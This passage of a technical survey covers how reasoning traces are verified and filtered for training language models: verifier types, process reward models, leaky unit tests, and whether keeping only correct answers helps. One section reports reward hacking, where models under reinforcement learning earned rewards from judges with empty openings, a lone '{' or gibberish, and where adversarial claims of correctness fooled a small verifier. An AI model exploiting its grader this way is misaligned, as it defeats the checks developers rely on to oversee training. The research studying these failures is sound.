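The comparison with RFT uses the same problems and the same correct solutions. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Student | Training examples | RFT | Trajectory Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
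| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

Trajectory Fusion did better in every comparison, though the gain was smaller when there was more data. Fusion also helped with long traces from a distilled R1 model, even though those traces presumably already contained backtracking. A student trained on them averaged 40.8% on AIME 2024 over 16 runs with fusion and 36.7% without. With short traces, the 16-run average on the same test was 15.6% with or without fusion, although a single run showed a gain of 6.6 points.

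The comparison uses equal numbers of examples, but the fused examples are longer and contain more solutions. Those extra solutions could help on their own, since both Yu and colleagues and Gurung and colleagues found that even wrong solutions can be useful training data. Training on the same wrong and correct attempts as separate examples would show whether joining them matters.

One of Deng and colleagues' tests does show that the choice of errors matters. With about 1.1 failed attempts per example in both cases, the model scored 43.2% on MATH when the failed attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they repeated the most common error.

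### Learning to recover or learning to err

The argument for including dead ends is that a student model trained only on clean solutions has no examples of what to do after a mistake. But the student may also learn to make the mistakes. In Trajectory Fusion, a problem that the teacher solves half the time can become an example that always starts with a failure, so failed openings can be more common in the training data than in the teacher's own attempts.

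Some dead ends are more dangerous to train on than others. In the Countdown search, the step "2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10" is true but doesn't lead to the target. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually contains a false statement, and the student learns to write it as confidently as a true one.

An output from Qin and colleagues' model shows both effects. Solving for an unknown $a$ in a problem about polynomials, the model writes $4a = -14$ where the correct value is $-12$. It then treats a check as passed even though one side is $-16$ and the other $-17$. At the next equation it reaches a contradiction, writes "Wait a second" and gets the correct answer by another route, without identifying the original slip. The model did recover, but the text alone can't show whether the training also made the slip more likely.

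To tell whether dead ends in the training traces do more harm than good, we would need to measure how often the student's first attempt is right and how often it recovers from a wrong one. Final scores combine the two. In Kim and colleagues' matched comparison, training on dead ends led to higher final scores, so any harm to first attempts was smaller than the benefit of recovery, at least after reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues' model became more accurate and less wasteful after training on its own successes, which suggests that a student can unlearn the detours it copied. But *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* found wordiness that suggests students trained only by imitation keep them.

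Qu and colleagues came closer to measuring recovery directly. They split traces from a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", cut each trace off after a given segment, and made the model answer at once. The progress made by a segment is

$$\text{accuracy after the segment} - \text{accuracy before it}.$$

Each new segment tended to raise accuracy in traces with 6 to 10 segments, but in traces with 41 to 45, additional segments often made no difference and sometimes lowered it. In these longer traces, a majority vote among answers given after fewer segments did better. Long traces mostly come from hard problems, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but a model can still keep writing "Wait" long after it has stopped correcting mistakes.

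*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to recognise when to go back, using a loss designed not to encourage the wrong steps. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, trained on every token, including those in the wrong steps.

### Sampling from models that already backtrack

Building traces from trees takes a lot of compute. With ASTRO's settings, 32 rounds of search could require up to 4,096 completions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, followed by a rewrite. A reasoning model writes a trace with backtracking in a single attempt. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* had already recommended distillation in November 2024 as the cheaper and more reliable source of long traces.

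Constructed traces can also be incoherent. Qin and colleagues reported that their trees had many useless nodes and that the steps after a reflection often did not depend on it. When a reasoning model backtracks, its mistake is still in its context, so its next steps can respond to it. A student trained on a reasoning model's traces also needs no warm start, and Qu and colleagues skipped it for models distilled from R1.

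Search is now often used only to choose among continuations that a reasoning model writes. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) produced 20,000 traces this way, mainly for creative writing, which has no answer key. Whenever Qwen3-32B writes a word such as "wait", the method samples several continuations and keeps the one most predictable to the model. This favours fluent text, which is not necessarily better reasoned.

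Written-out searches are still useful when a program can search well and a developer wants the model to follow a particular procedure. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) uses them for logical deduction. It translates the steps of A\*, an algorithm that expands the option with the lowest estimated total cost, into ordinary language and trains a pretrained model on them.

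## Verifiers and the errors they make

Developers usually use a verifier to select the traces a student model will train on, whether those traces come from plain sampling or from a search. When they call the resulting data correct, they mean that it passed a particular check. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore recommends that they report their answer extraction method, the verifier version, the filtering rule and its known failure modes.

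### Six kinds of verifier

The table lists the kinds of verifier roughly from strictest to least strict. Several examples use the fence problem, whose answer is 13 posts.

| Verifier | What a pass certifies | A mistake it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Accepts a proof of "12" because the formal statement counts gaps instead of posts |
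| Unit tests | The program gives the right output on the tested inputs | Accepts a search for the largest number that starts from 0, because no test uses only negative numbers |
| Answer match | The final answer agrees with the answer key | Rejects 0.5π when the key has 90° |
| Agreement among samples | The model often gives this answer | Accepts "12" because most samples counted the gaps |
| Model as judge | Another model approved the response | Accepts a reply that consists of "Thought process:" |
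| Process reward model | A trained model gave every step a high score | Rejects the long fence trace because it says "12 posts" before correcting itself |

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It is very reliable about the proof, but someone has to translate the problem into a formal language first, and the checker can't detect a translation that states a different problem. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates ordinary reasoning traces into a formal language and checks their steps. Valid steps don't guarantee that the conclusion follows from them, so the method uses a language model to judge whether it does.

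Choosing answers by agreement among samples doesn't require an answer key, so it is easy to apply, but it can select a wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

A process reward model scores every step of a trace, but less reliably than an answer matcher checks the final answer. A stricter verifier therefore doesn't necessarily examine more of the trace.

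### Why the same verifier does worse on hard problems

Two numbers describe a verifier's accuracy. The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of correct traces that it accepts, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong traces that it accepts. If the pass rate is $p$, then a share $pt$ of all samples is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. The share of kept traces that are truly correct is therefore

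$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct traces and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 2,000 samples, it would keep the following:

| Pass rate | Correct traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Share of kept traces that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 360 | 80 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 99 | 15% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but far more of the traces it checks are wrong when the problem is hard, so it accepts more wrong ones. Hard problems yield few correct traces, and the traces accepted for them are the least likely to be correct. Drawing more samples produces more accepted traces but doesn't change the proportion that are correct.

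A stricter verifier helps. At a pass rate of 0.05, one that accepted half of the correct traces and 0.5% of the wrong ones would give data that is 84% correct. The developer would need about 40 samples for each correct trace kept, up from 22.

If "correct" means that the reasoning is valid, the answer format also matters. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will match the key a quarter of the time. If it reasons validly in 5% of attempts and guesses in the rest, only 17% of the traces with the right answer contain valid reasoning. With AIME's thousand possible answers, the same calculation gives 98%. The true figure for AIME is probably lower, because bad reasoning doesn't produce uniformly random answers, but a large range of possible answers still makes lucky matches much rarer.

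A developer can also use a check that takes few resources to decide when to run one that takes more. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best policy when the first check gives a calibrated score $W$, meaning that a fraction $W$ of the traces with that score are correct. Suppose running the second check carries a penalty of 1, and accepting a wrong trace or rejecting a correct one carries a penalty of 4. Without the second check, the expected penalty is $4(1-W)$ for accepting and $4W$ for rejecting. The best policy is then to accept traces that score above 0.75, reject those below 0.25 and run the second check on the rest. If the penalty for accepting a wrong trace were 20, the upper threshold would rise to 0.95.

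To be useful, a low-compute check has to be calibrated and also give many scores near 0 or 1. A check that scores every trace at the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate good traces from bad ones.

### Answer matchers that reject equivalent answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular answer matchers for mathematics. They had several models answer questions from four training datasets, then used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the answer key. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

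When the matchers checked responses from a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct responses on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. On a set of general science questions, one matcher accepted only 47% of correct responses. Typical failures include rejecting "3 hours" when the answer key has "180 minutes", or equivalent expressions that the rules can't convert into each other.

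Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the matchers rejected more correct responses from stronger models, because those models solve more of the complex questions whose answers are hard to compare. Filtering with a matcher therefore removes some of the hard problems that are already scarce in sampled data. A matcher can also make a problem seem harder than it is, because the measured pass rate counts every correct answer it rejects as a failure.

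One remedy is to run the matcher first and have a model check only the answers it rejects. In the same tests, this hybrid raised the share of correct responses recognised by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model as the verifier became very important in training when the answers were hard to match. A strong verifier probably matters less for competition problems, whose answers are mostly plain numbers.

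### Unit tests that accept the same wrong program every time

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the opposite error with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and another project wrote about 105 more for each. Zhang trained small models by reinforcement learning with the original tests as the reward, then examined programs that passed these tests but failed the newer ones.

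For the first of three models, Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward. Real bugs accounted for 47.6% of them, and faults in the tests could explain many of the others. For the other two models, the shares due to real bugs were 45.4% and 62.8%.

When a set of tests misses a bug, it misses it every time the model writes that program. This fills the dataset with copies of one mistake, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many samples. Zhang cites an audit of two programming benchmarks other than MBPP, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

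Developers can identify problems with weak tests before training, with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with higher counts also tended to produce more wrongly rewarded programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). However, replacing the weak tests hardly changed the small models' final scores.

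### Judges that approve empty replies

A model used as a judge can recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, but it can also approve a reply that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this error when a reinforcement-learning run collapsed. The model being trained had started to write little more than openings such as "Solution", and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them.

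The team then sent ten meaningless replies to a range of judges, along with the question and the reference answer. These are the shares of replies that the judges approved on a dataset covering many subjects:

| Judge | A blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
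| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge themselves. They started from 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 replies that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. Training on this mixture nearly eliminated the false approvals, and the judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped reliably, unlike having judges reason before deciding or taking a majority vote.

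All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the two strongest general models already did well on this dataset. Small judges remain a concern, though, because developers often choose them to save money. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers, which made it more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to mislead. It approved wrong answers with adversarial openings, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct, 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Later in a reinforcement-learning run, the model being trained learned to earn rewards from this verifier with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

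Verifiers that output only a verdict, with no written reasoning, were much harder to mislead. One approved at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in each of six main types of attack.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning, because an ordinary model rarely answers a question with just a colon. But if a developer repeats the sampling, filtering and fine-tuning with the same judge, replies that exploit the judge could become more common with each round.

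### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Even a perfect answer match shows only that the answer is correct. Estimates of how often correct answers come with invalid reasoning vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 traces and found 24 with a correct answer and an error in the reasoning. In 22 of these, the trace still contained a valid argument for the answer, for example because the model had corrected its mistake. The other two had no valid argument. In one of them, about the effect of a mute on a model of a violin, the argument didn't support the claim that a certain parameter would fall, although the weight of the mute does lower it.

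In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) checked a much larger set of 674,000 mathematical responses that came from a public dataset and had passed an answer check. Their verifier read each response eight times and flagged the 53,700 in which it reported an error at least six times. Human experts examined 50 of these and confirmed errors in 44, which implies that about 7% of the whole set is flawed. Of the 44, 24 had faulty logic, and in another 19 the model had changed the problem or added a false condition. The true share could be higher than 7%, since the verifier presumably missed some errors.

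By contrast, very few of the correct geometry answers that Yue and Qu collected from a small model had adequate support. Invalid reasoning therefore seems uncommon when a strong model writes mathematics but very common when a weak model attempts problems beyond its ability.

Checking for false statements would miss some of these traces. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studied failed solutions to word problems and found an identifiable false equation in only 32.9% of them. One solution's only mistake is to multiply 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for, and all four of its equations are true. A detector based on internal signs of error, such as false equations, flagged 18.3% of the correct solutions but only 12% of those that correctly carried out a wrong plan.

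### How process reward models learn to score steps

A process reward model should catch errors that an answer check misses. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team trained several:

1. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write 6 to 8 solutions to each.
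2. They split the solutions into steps at the blank lines.
3. They gave each step a yes-or-no label from eight rollouts and discarded everything after the first wrong step.
4. They took a fine-tuned language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one score. They trained it to predict the label at the end of each step.

The team then compared rollout labels with labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge and with an existing set of human labels. In one test, ProcessBench, the reward model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score for this test is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. In the other test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

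| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. Rollouts measure the chance of reaching the right answer, so a scorer trained on them is relatively good at predicting answers and poor at finding mistakes. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the scorer trained on rollouts accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions and located the error in 12.1% of the flawed ones. The scorer trained on human labels accepted 86.3% of the sound solutions and located the error in 29.8% of the flawed ones. None of the three scorers picked solutions as well as a majority vote, which reached 66.2%.

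Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on which step contained the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting scorer did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter model they released, built with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points.

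Errors were still hard to find in solutions that had flawed steps but correct answers. The released model found the error in 53.9% of these solutions on average, and a 72-billion-parameter version found it in 58.1%. The other open process reward models all averaged below 50%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data averaged 3.8%. Several of the older models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had mostly learned to judge the answer.

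On the hardest problems, the 7-billion-parameter model detected 56.0% of the flawed traces that had passed an answer check and accepted 83.0% of the sound ones. If 7% of the traces that pass an answer check are flawed, then by a rough estimate, using the model as an additional filter would reduce that share to about 4% and discard 17% of the sound traces.

### Checking a summary of a long trace

ProcessBench uses solutions from models that don't write long chains of thought. A long chain is harder to score step by step because the model may later correct a false step. Wu and colleagues' Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV) avoids this difficulty by checking a summary of the chain. Another model writes the summary, keeping the steps that lead to the answer and leaving out abandoned attempts. OPV then looks for the first wrong step in the summary.

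To train OPV, the team had its current version check each summary several times. When the verdicts disagreed, the team usually sent the summary to human experts, who marked the first error and explained it. The team then trained the next version on verdicts that matched the experts', followed by reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 for judging a sound solution flawed or a flawed one sound. Otherwise it was positive, but smaller the further the predicted error was from the real one. After several rounds, the experts had annotated more than 40,000 solutions.

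On 2,200 held-out solutions, the 32-billion-parameter OPV had an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contained an error, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. But summaries can introduce errors. In the check of 50 responses, two of the six mistaken flags came from summaries that had left out part of a sound argument.

A pass from OPV means that the trace contains a sound argument, but a student usually trains on the full trace, including the abandoned attempts that the summary omits and OPV therefore doesn't check.

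### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Training models repeatedly on model-written data can make them worse, an effect called model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good a verifier has to be to prevent it. They analyse a simple case in which a model learns to sort points into two classes from another model's labels. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability $t$ and each wrong one with probability $f$.

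With unlimited data, they prove that the student becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

$$\frac{1}{1 + f/t},$$

and perfectly wrong if it is above. Writing the error rate as $1-p$ and rearranging gives $pt > (1-p)f$. In other words, more than half of the kept labels must be correct. The verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ meets this condition when the pass rate is above about 0.053, so the example with a pass rate of 0.05 falls just short. With no verifier at all, the pass rate would have to exceed 0.5.

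The threshold is so sharp because there are only two classes, so all the wrong labels for a given example are the same. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ, so the correct answer could be the most common without being in the majority. But a bug that the unit tests always miss acts much like a wrong label in the two-class case.

Feng and colleagues also trained small models to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The generator's predictions were within 1% of the true values for about 20% of matrices. A student trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the generator, but training only on the accurate ones nearly doubled the accuracy. Students began to beat the generator when the verifier kept all the accurate predictions and roughly half of the others. Only about a third of this training data would have been accurate, so the threshold of one half does not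 hold exactly here. Many of the inaccurate predictions were near misses, which probably made them less harmful.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a third experiment, a fine-tuned Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and a student model was trained on a selection of them. The student outperformed the generator when the selected summaries were those most predictable to Llama-2 itself. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries.

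*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that are still learning from their mistakes. It distinguishes soundness errors, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one. The paper derives the best possible trade-off between the two and shows that allowing one more soundness error can prevent arbitrarily many completeness errors.

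Suppose a verifier has to learn which one of 1,000 kinds of step is invalid. If it may never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each kind the first time it appears, and it can make 999 completeness errors before it has identified the invalid kind. If it may make one soundness error, it can accept every step until the invalid kind appears, and it makes no mistakes after that.

Balcan and colleagues argue that soundness matters more than completeness when generating traces, because a system can sample another step after wrongly rejecting a good one, but it builds on any bad step it accepts. They prove that filtering each step with a suitable verifier can make a generator reliable even if it has only a small chance of writing a correct next step. Their theory assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it, and it doesn't require steps to make progress.

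### Building checkable problems outside mathematics and code

Most verifiers need an answer key or tests, which are scarce outside mathematics and programming. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) provides 8,729 problems in 12 areas, including chemistry, finance, logic and medicine. Most come with a program that computes the answer, often using a specialist library. One finance problem, for instance, is to price a bond.

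These problems serve as examples for new ones. One language model writes a question and another writes a program to answer it. A third model works out an answer in ordinary language, and the system keeps the question if the two answers agree. Agreement between different methods is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among samples from one method, but an ambiguous question can still lead both methods to the same wrong answer.

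The easiest questions to verify in *Loong* were also the easiest to solve. In physics, 93.9% of the new questions passed the checks when the writer imitated a few examples. When it was told to make existing questions more complex, 29.8% failed the judging model's check and another 14.0% came with programs that didn't run. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 93.2% of the questions written by imitation, compared with 70.3% of the more complex ones. *Loong* leaves training a model on such data to future work.

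*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the verifier instead of the answer. For many puzzles, checking a solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, is much easier than finding one. Given about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that each generate puzzles of one type and check the solutions. He, Weir and colleagues dropped faulty programs and those whose puzzles didn't get harder at higher difficulty settings. The remaining 418 programs generated 16,000 puzzles.

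Reinforcement learning on the puzzles, with verifiers checking the answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. The score was 68.8% when answer keys that Claude had worked out in ordinary language replaced the verifiers, and 74.9% when programs that Claude wrote computed the answer keys. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from running code, whether the code solves the puzzle or only checks the answer. On a harder collection, the three methods scored within half a point of one another.

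Variety among the verifiers also seemed to help. With the total held at about 16,000 puzzles, a model trained on 400 types scored 75.2%, against 69.9% for 100 types and 71.2% for 25. Some of the keywords came from the tasks in Big-Bench Hard, so having more types may also have brought the training puzzles closer to the test. Using more verifiers also limits the effect of a bug in any one of them, since it affects every puzzle of that type, or about 40 puzzles with 400 types and 640 with 25.

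## Does keeping only correct answers make better students?

Developers accept the cost and the errors of verifiers because they expect filtered traces to train better students. The reasoning behind this has three premises, although people rarely state the last one:

1. Students learn to imitate their training traces, including the mistakes.
2. Traces with wrong answers contain bad reasoning, and traces with right answers mostly don't.
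3. A filter that removes wrong answers removes little else of value.

If all three hold, a student trained on filtered traces should beat a student trained on the same number of unfiltered ones.

### Filtered answers against a random half

Guha and colleagues tested that prediction. In each subject they collected 63,200 answers from R1, 16 per question, applied a filter, and trained their usual student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. Two of the filters were meant to select correct answers. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was right, given the question. In the other, it compared all 16 answers to a question and kept those that matched the most common result. The control was a random half of the answers.

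These are the student's average scores on all eight tests, by the subject of the training questions:

| Answers used | Number | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| A random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Those agreeing with the majority | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Those judged correct | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

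In mathematics and science, both correctness filters did worse than the random half. In programming they did better, by 1.5 and 0.9 points. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so most of these gaps are weak evidence in either direction. The clearest gap is in mathematics. On the three mathematics tests alone, the student scored 61.4 with judged answers and 64.8 with random ones, but on science it scored 48.3 with judged answers and 46.7 with random ones.

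Guha and colleagues also tried filters for length, language and style. No filter of any kind beat training on all 63,200 answers by more than 0.1 points. The comparison favours the unfiltered set because it is twice as large, but a developer who has already generated the answers faces the same choice. The team had filtered an early dataset for correctness but left the final one unfiltered.

The experiment is weaker evidence about good verifiers. GPT-4o-mini had no answer key and was judging a much stronger reasoner, so it probably rejected many correct answers to hard questions. If R1 answered most questions correctly, even a perfect filter would have removed few examples.

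### Training on wrong answers alone

Yu and colleagues trained students on nothing but failures. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style problems from Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off. An answer matcher accepted 22,222 of the solutions and rejected 25,778. Each student then trained on one set or the other. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Incorrect traces only |
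|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues pool these results with a second set of runs that used a different loss. On average, the students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the others and kept 94.7% of the improvement, but Llama kept only 79% of its improvement with the ordinary loss.

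The team repeated the comparison on the two smallest students with a teacher from Google's Gemma family, with long traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, and with science questions. That makes ten comparisons on mathematics with the ordinary loss. Students trained on correct traces scored higher in nine of them, and their average lead over all ten was a little under one point. With the long traces, which are closest to what reasoning models usually train on, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% after correct traces and 44.4% after incorrect ones. So correctness seems to help in mathematics, but only slightly. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the students trained on incorrect traces scored higher in four of six comparisons.

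The set of incorrect traces is 16% larger than the correct set. It also leans towards harder problems, because it includes problems the teacher never solved and excludes those it always solved. If students learn more from harder problems, this could hide some of the harm from wrong answers. The difference in difficulty probably matters little here, since Yu and colleagues found that students learned about as much from problems they could already solve as from a random selection. Some traces in the incorrect set may also have right answers that the matcher failed to recognise, though this should be rare when most answers are plain numbers.

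In a further test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when the researchers added five incorrect traces for every correct one. The second score is almost exactly what it reached with all 22,222 correct traces. But the mixture was six times as large, and the model made 15 passes through both sets, so it also trained for six times as long. Adding 2,560 more correct traces instead might have helped as much or more. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew, which suggests that incorrect traces are mainly useful when correct ones are scarce.

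### Do students copy the mistakes?

A student model can get much better at solving problems after training only on wrong answers to them. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of its training problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces, and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. If the student had simply memorised the incorrect traces, it should have done badly on these problems.

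One likely reason is that mistakes vary from trace to trace while sound steps repeat. Sixteen attempts at a problem may contain several different slips, but most attempts set up the same equation. Fine-tuning most strongly reinforces what the traces have in common. A mistake that recurs across traces should therefore be a greater risk to students, as the wrong labels were in Feng and colleagues' two-class theory.

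Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, deliberately put mistakes in the traces. They used questions about short texts, such as which other employer a man worked for while he was at a certain university. For each question, a program wrote a two-step trace that identified the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. In a second version of the dataset, every trace had the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, but was still followed by the correct answer.

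Students trained on the second version copied the mistakes. In one example, a small Llama model misclassified the question and quoted an irrelevant job from 1959, but still gave the right employer. Across the datasets, training on incorrect traces did not consistently make final answers less accurate. Correct traces were also not a reliable sign of correct answers, since they led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems.

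However, these questions barely need a trace. On one of the datasets, Qwen3-1.7B answered 6.4% correctly before training and 60.3% after training on the answers alone. A student that can produce the answer directly has little need to rely on the trace. In a long mathematical solution, the answer depends on the preceding steps, so training the student to write false steps should do more damage.

### How much of a wrong trace is wrong

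The premise that wrong answers mark bad reasoning is the weakest of the three. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the problem is to multiply

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

A correct trace rewrites each factor as $(n+1)/n$, cancels almost everything, and gets 502. An incorrect trace uses the same method but starts counting at 2 instead of 1, and gets 503/2. Apart from that slip, the incorrect trace shows well how to solve the problem.

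In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten traces with correct answers and ten with incorrect answers from Gemma-2-27B on the same questions. Four of the traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed, while six of those with incorrect answers had only minor faults. For a Qwen teacher, the corresponding counts were two and seven. In one of the flawed traces, the model counts the ways to choose four courses that include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counts one case three times, leaves out the others, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happens to be right.

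Twenty traces per teacher are too few to give precise rates, but they suggest that an answer check is quite poor at separating good reasoning from bad, at least for teachers like these. A filter that rejects many nearly sound traces and accepts some unsound ones is unlikely to help much.

This doesn't mean that students can learn from any text that looks like reasoning. Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture:

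| Training data | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Correct traces | 23% |
| Ordinary incorrect traces | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed, 75% correct | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

The student model performed worse as more of its training traces were nonsense, and training on nonsense alone left it worse than it was before training. Ordinary failed traces did about as much harm as replacing a quarter of the correct traces with nonsense.

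Yu and colleagues accept the same limit on their own result, claiming only that students tolerate local errors. Their teacher was competent, so many of its failures were near misses. A weak teacher working beyond its ability is a different case. Even the correct geometry answers that Yue and Qu examined rarely had adequate support, so checking answers would not have fixed that dataset, and the model's failures were probably worse.

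### What a filter throws away

Filtering may also remove something useful. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, put this forward to explain a result from a project on shortening long traces. They had a reasoning model solve the 1,000 problems from s1 again. They cut each trace down to the part that an ordinary model needed to reach the answer, and trained the reasoning model on the shortened traces. For comparison, they trained it on only the 421 traces with correct answers:

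| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| The 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

By their account, the answer check mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, which were the examples most relevant to hard problems at test time.

The scores are weak evidence. One training set is more than twice the size of the other. Each test has 30 problems, and every score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, which is what a single run would give. The gap is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. But in the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the full set scores 32.7% on HMMT, about the same as the model trained on correct traces in this comparison. Training on either set also made the model much worse on AIME, partly because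 of the shorter traces.

The explanation is still plausible, because an answer check removes more traces from hard problems than from easy ones. The harm could come from losing long traces or from losing hard problems. Guha and colleagues tested the effect of length by keeping either the 8 longest or the 8 shortest of the 16 answers to each question. Compared with training on a random half, training on the longest answers raised scores by about a point in science and programming and lowered them by about a point in mathematics. Training on the shortest raised the programming score by 2.2 points and lowered the others by half a point or less. Preferring longer answers therefore had no consistent benefit when the questions were held fixed. If filtering does harm by discarding hard attempts, the cause is more likely the loss of hard problems than the loss of long traces.

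A developer can test this with little compute by comparing the 421 correct traces with 421 random ones from the same thousand. Or they can pair each correct trace with an incorrect one for the same problem, so that the two sets match in both size and difficulty.

### Tasks where correct traces clearly win

Chandra and colleagues came close to such a paired design. They drew 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem where they could. Where they couldn't, they kept the sets of correct and incorrect traces about equal in size. They also trained students on human-written solutions, except for Countdown, which has none. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MBPP consists of short Python problems.

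| Task | Student | Human solutions | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
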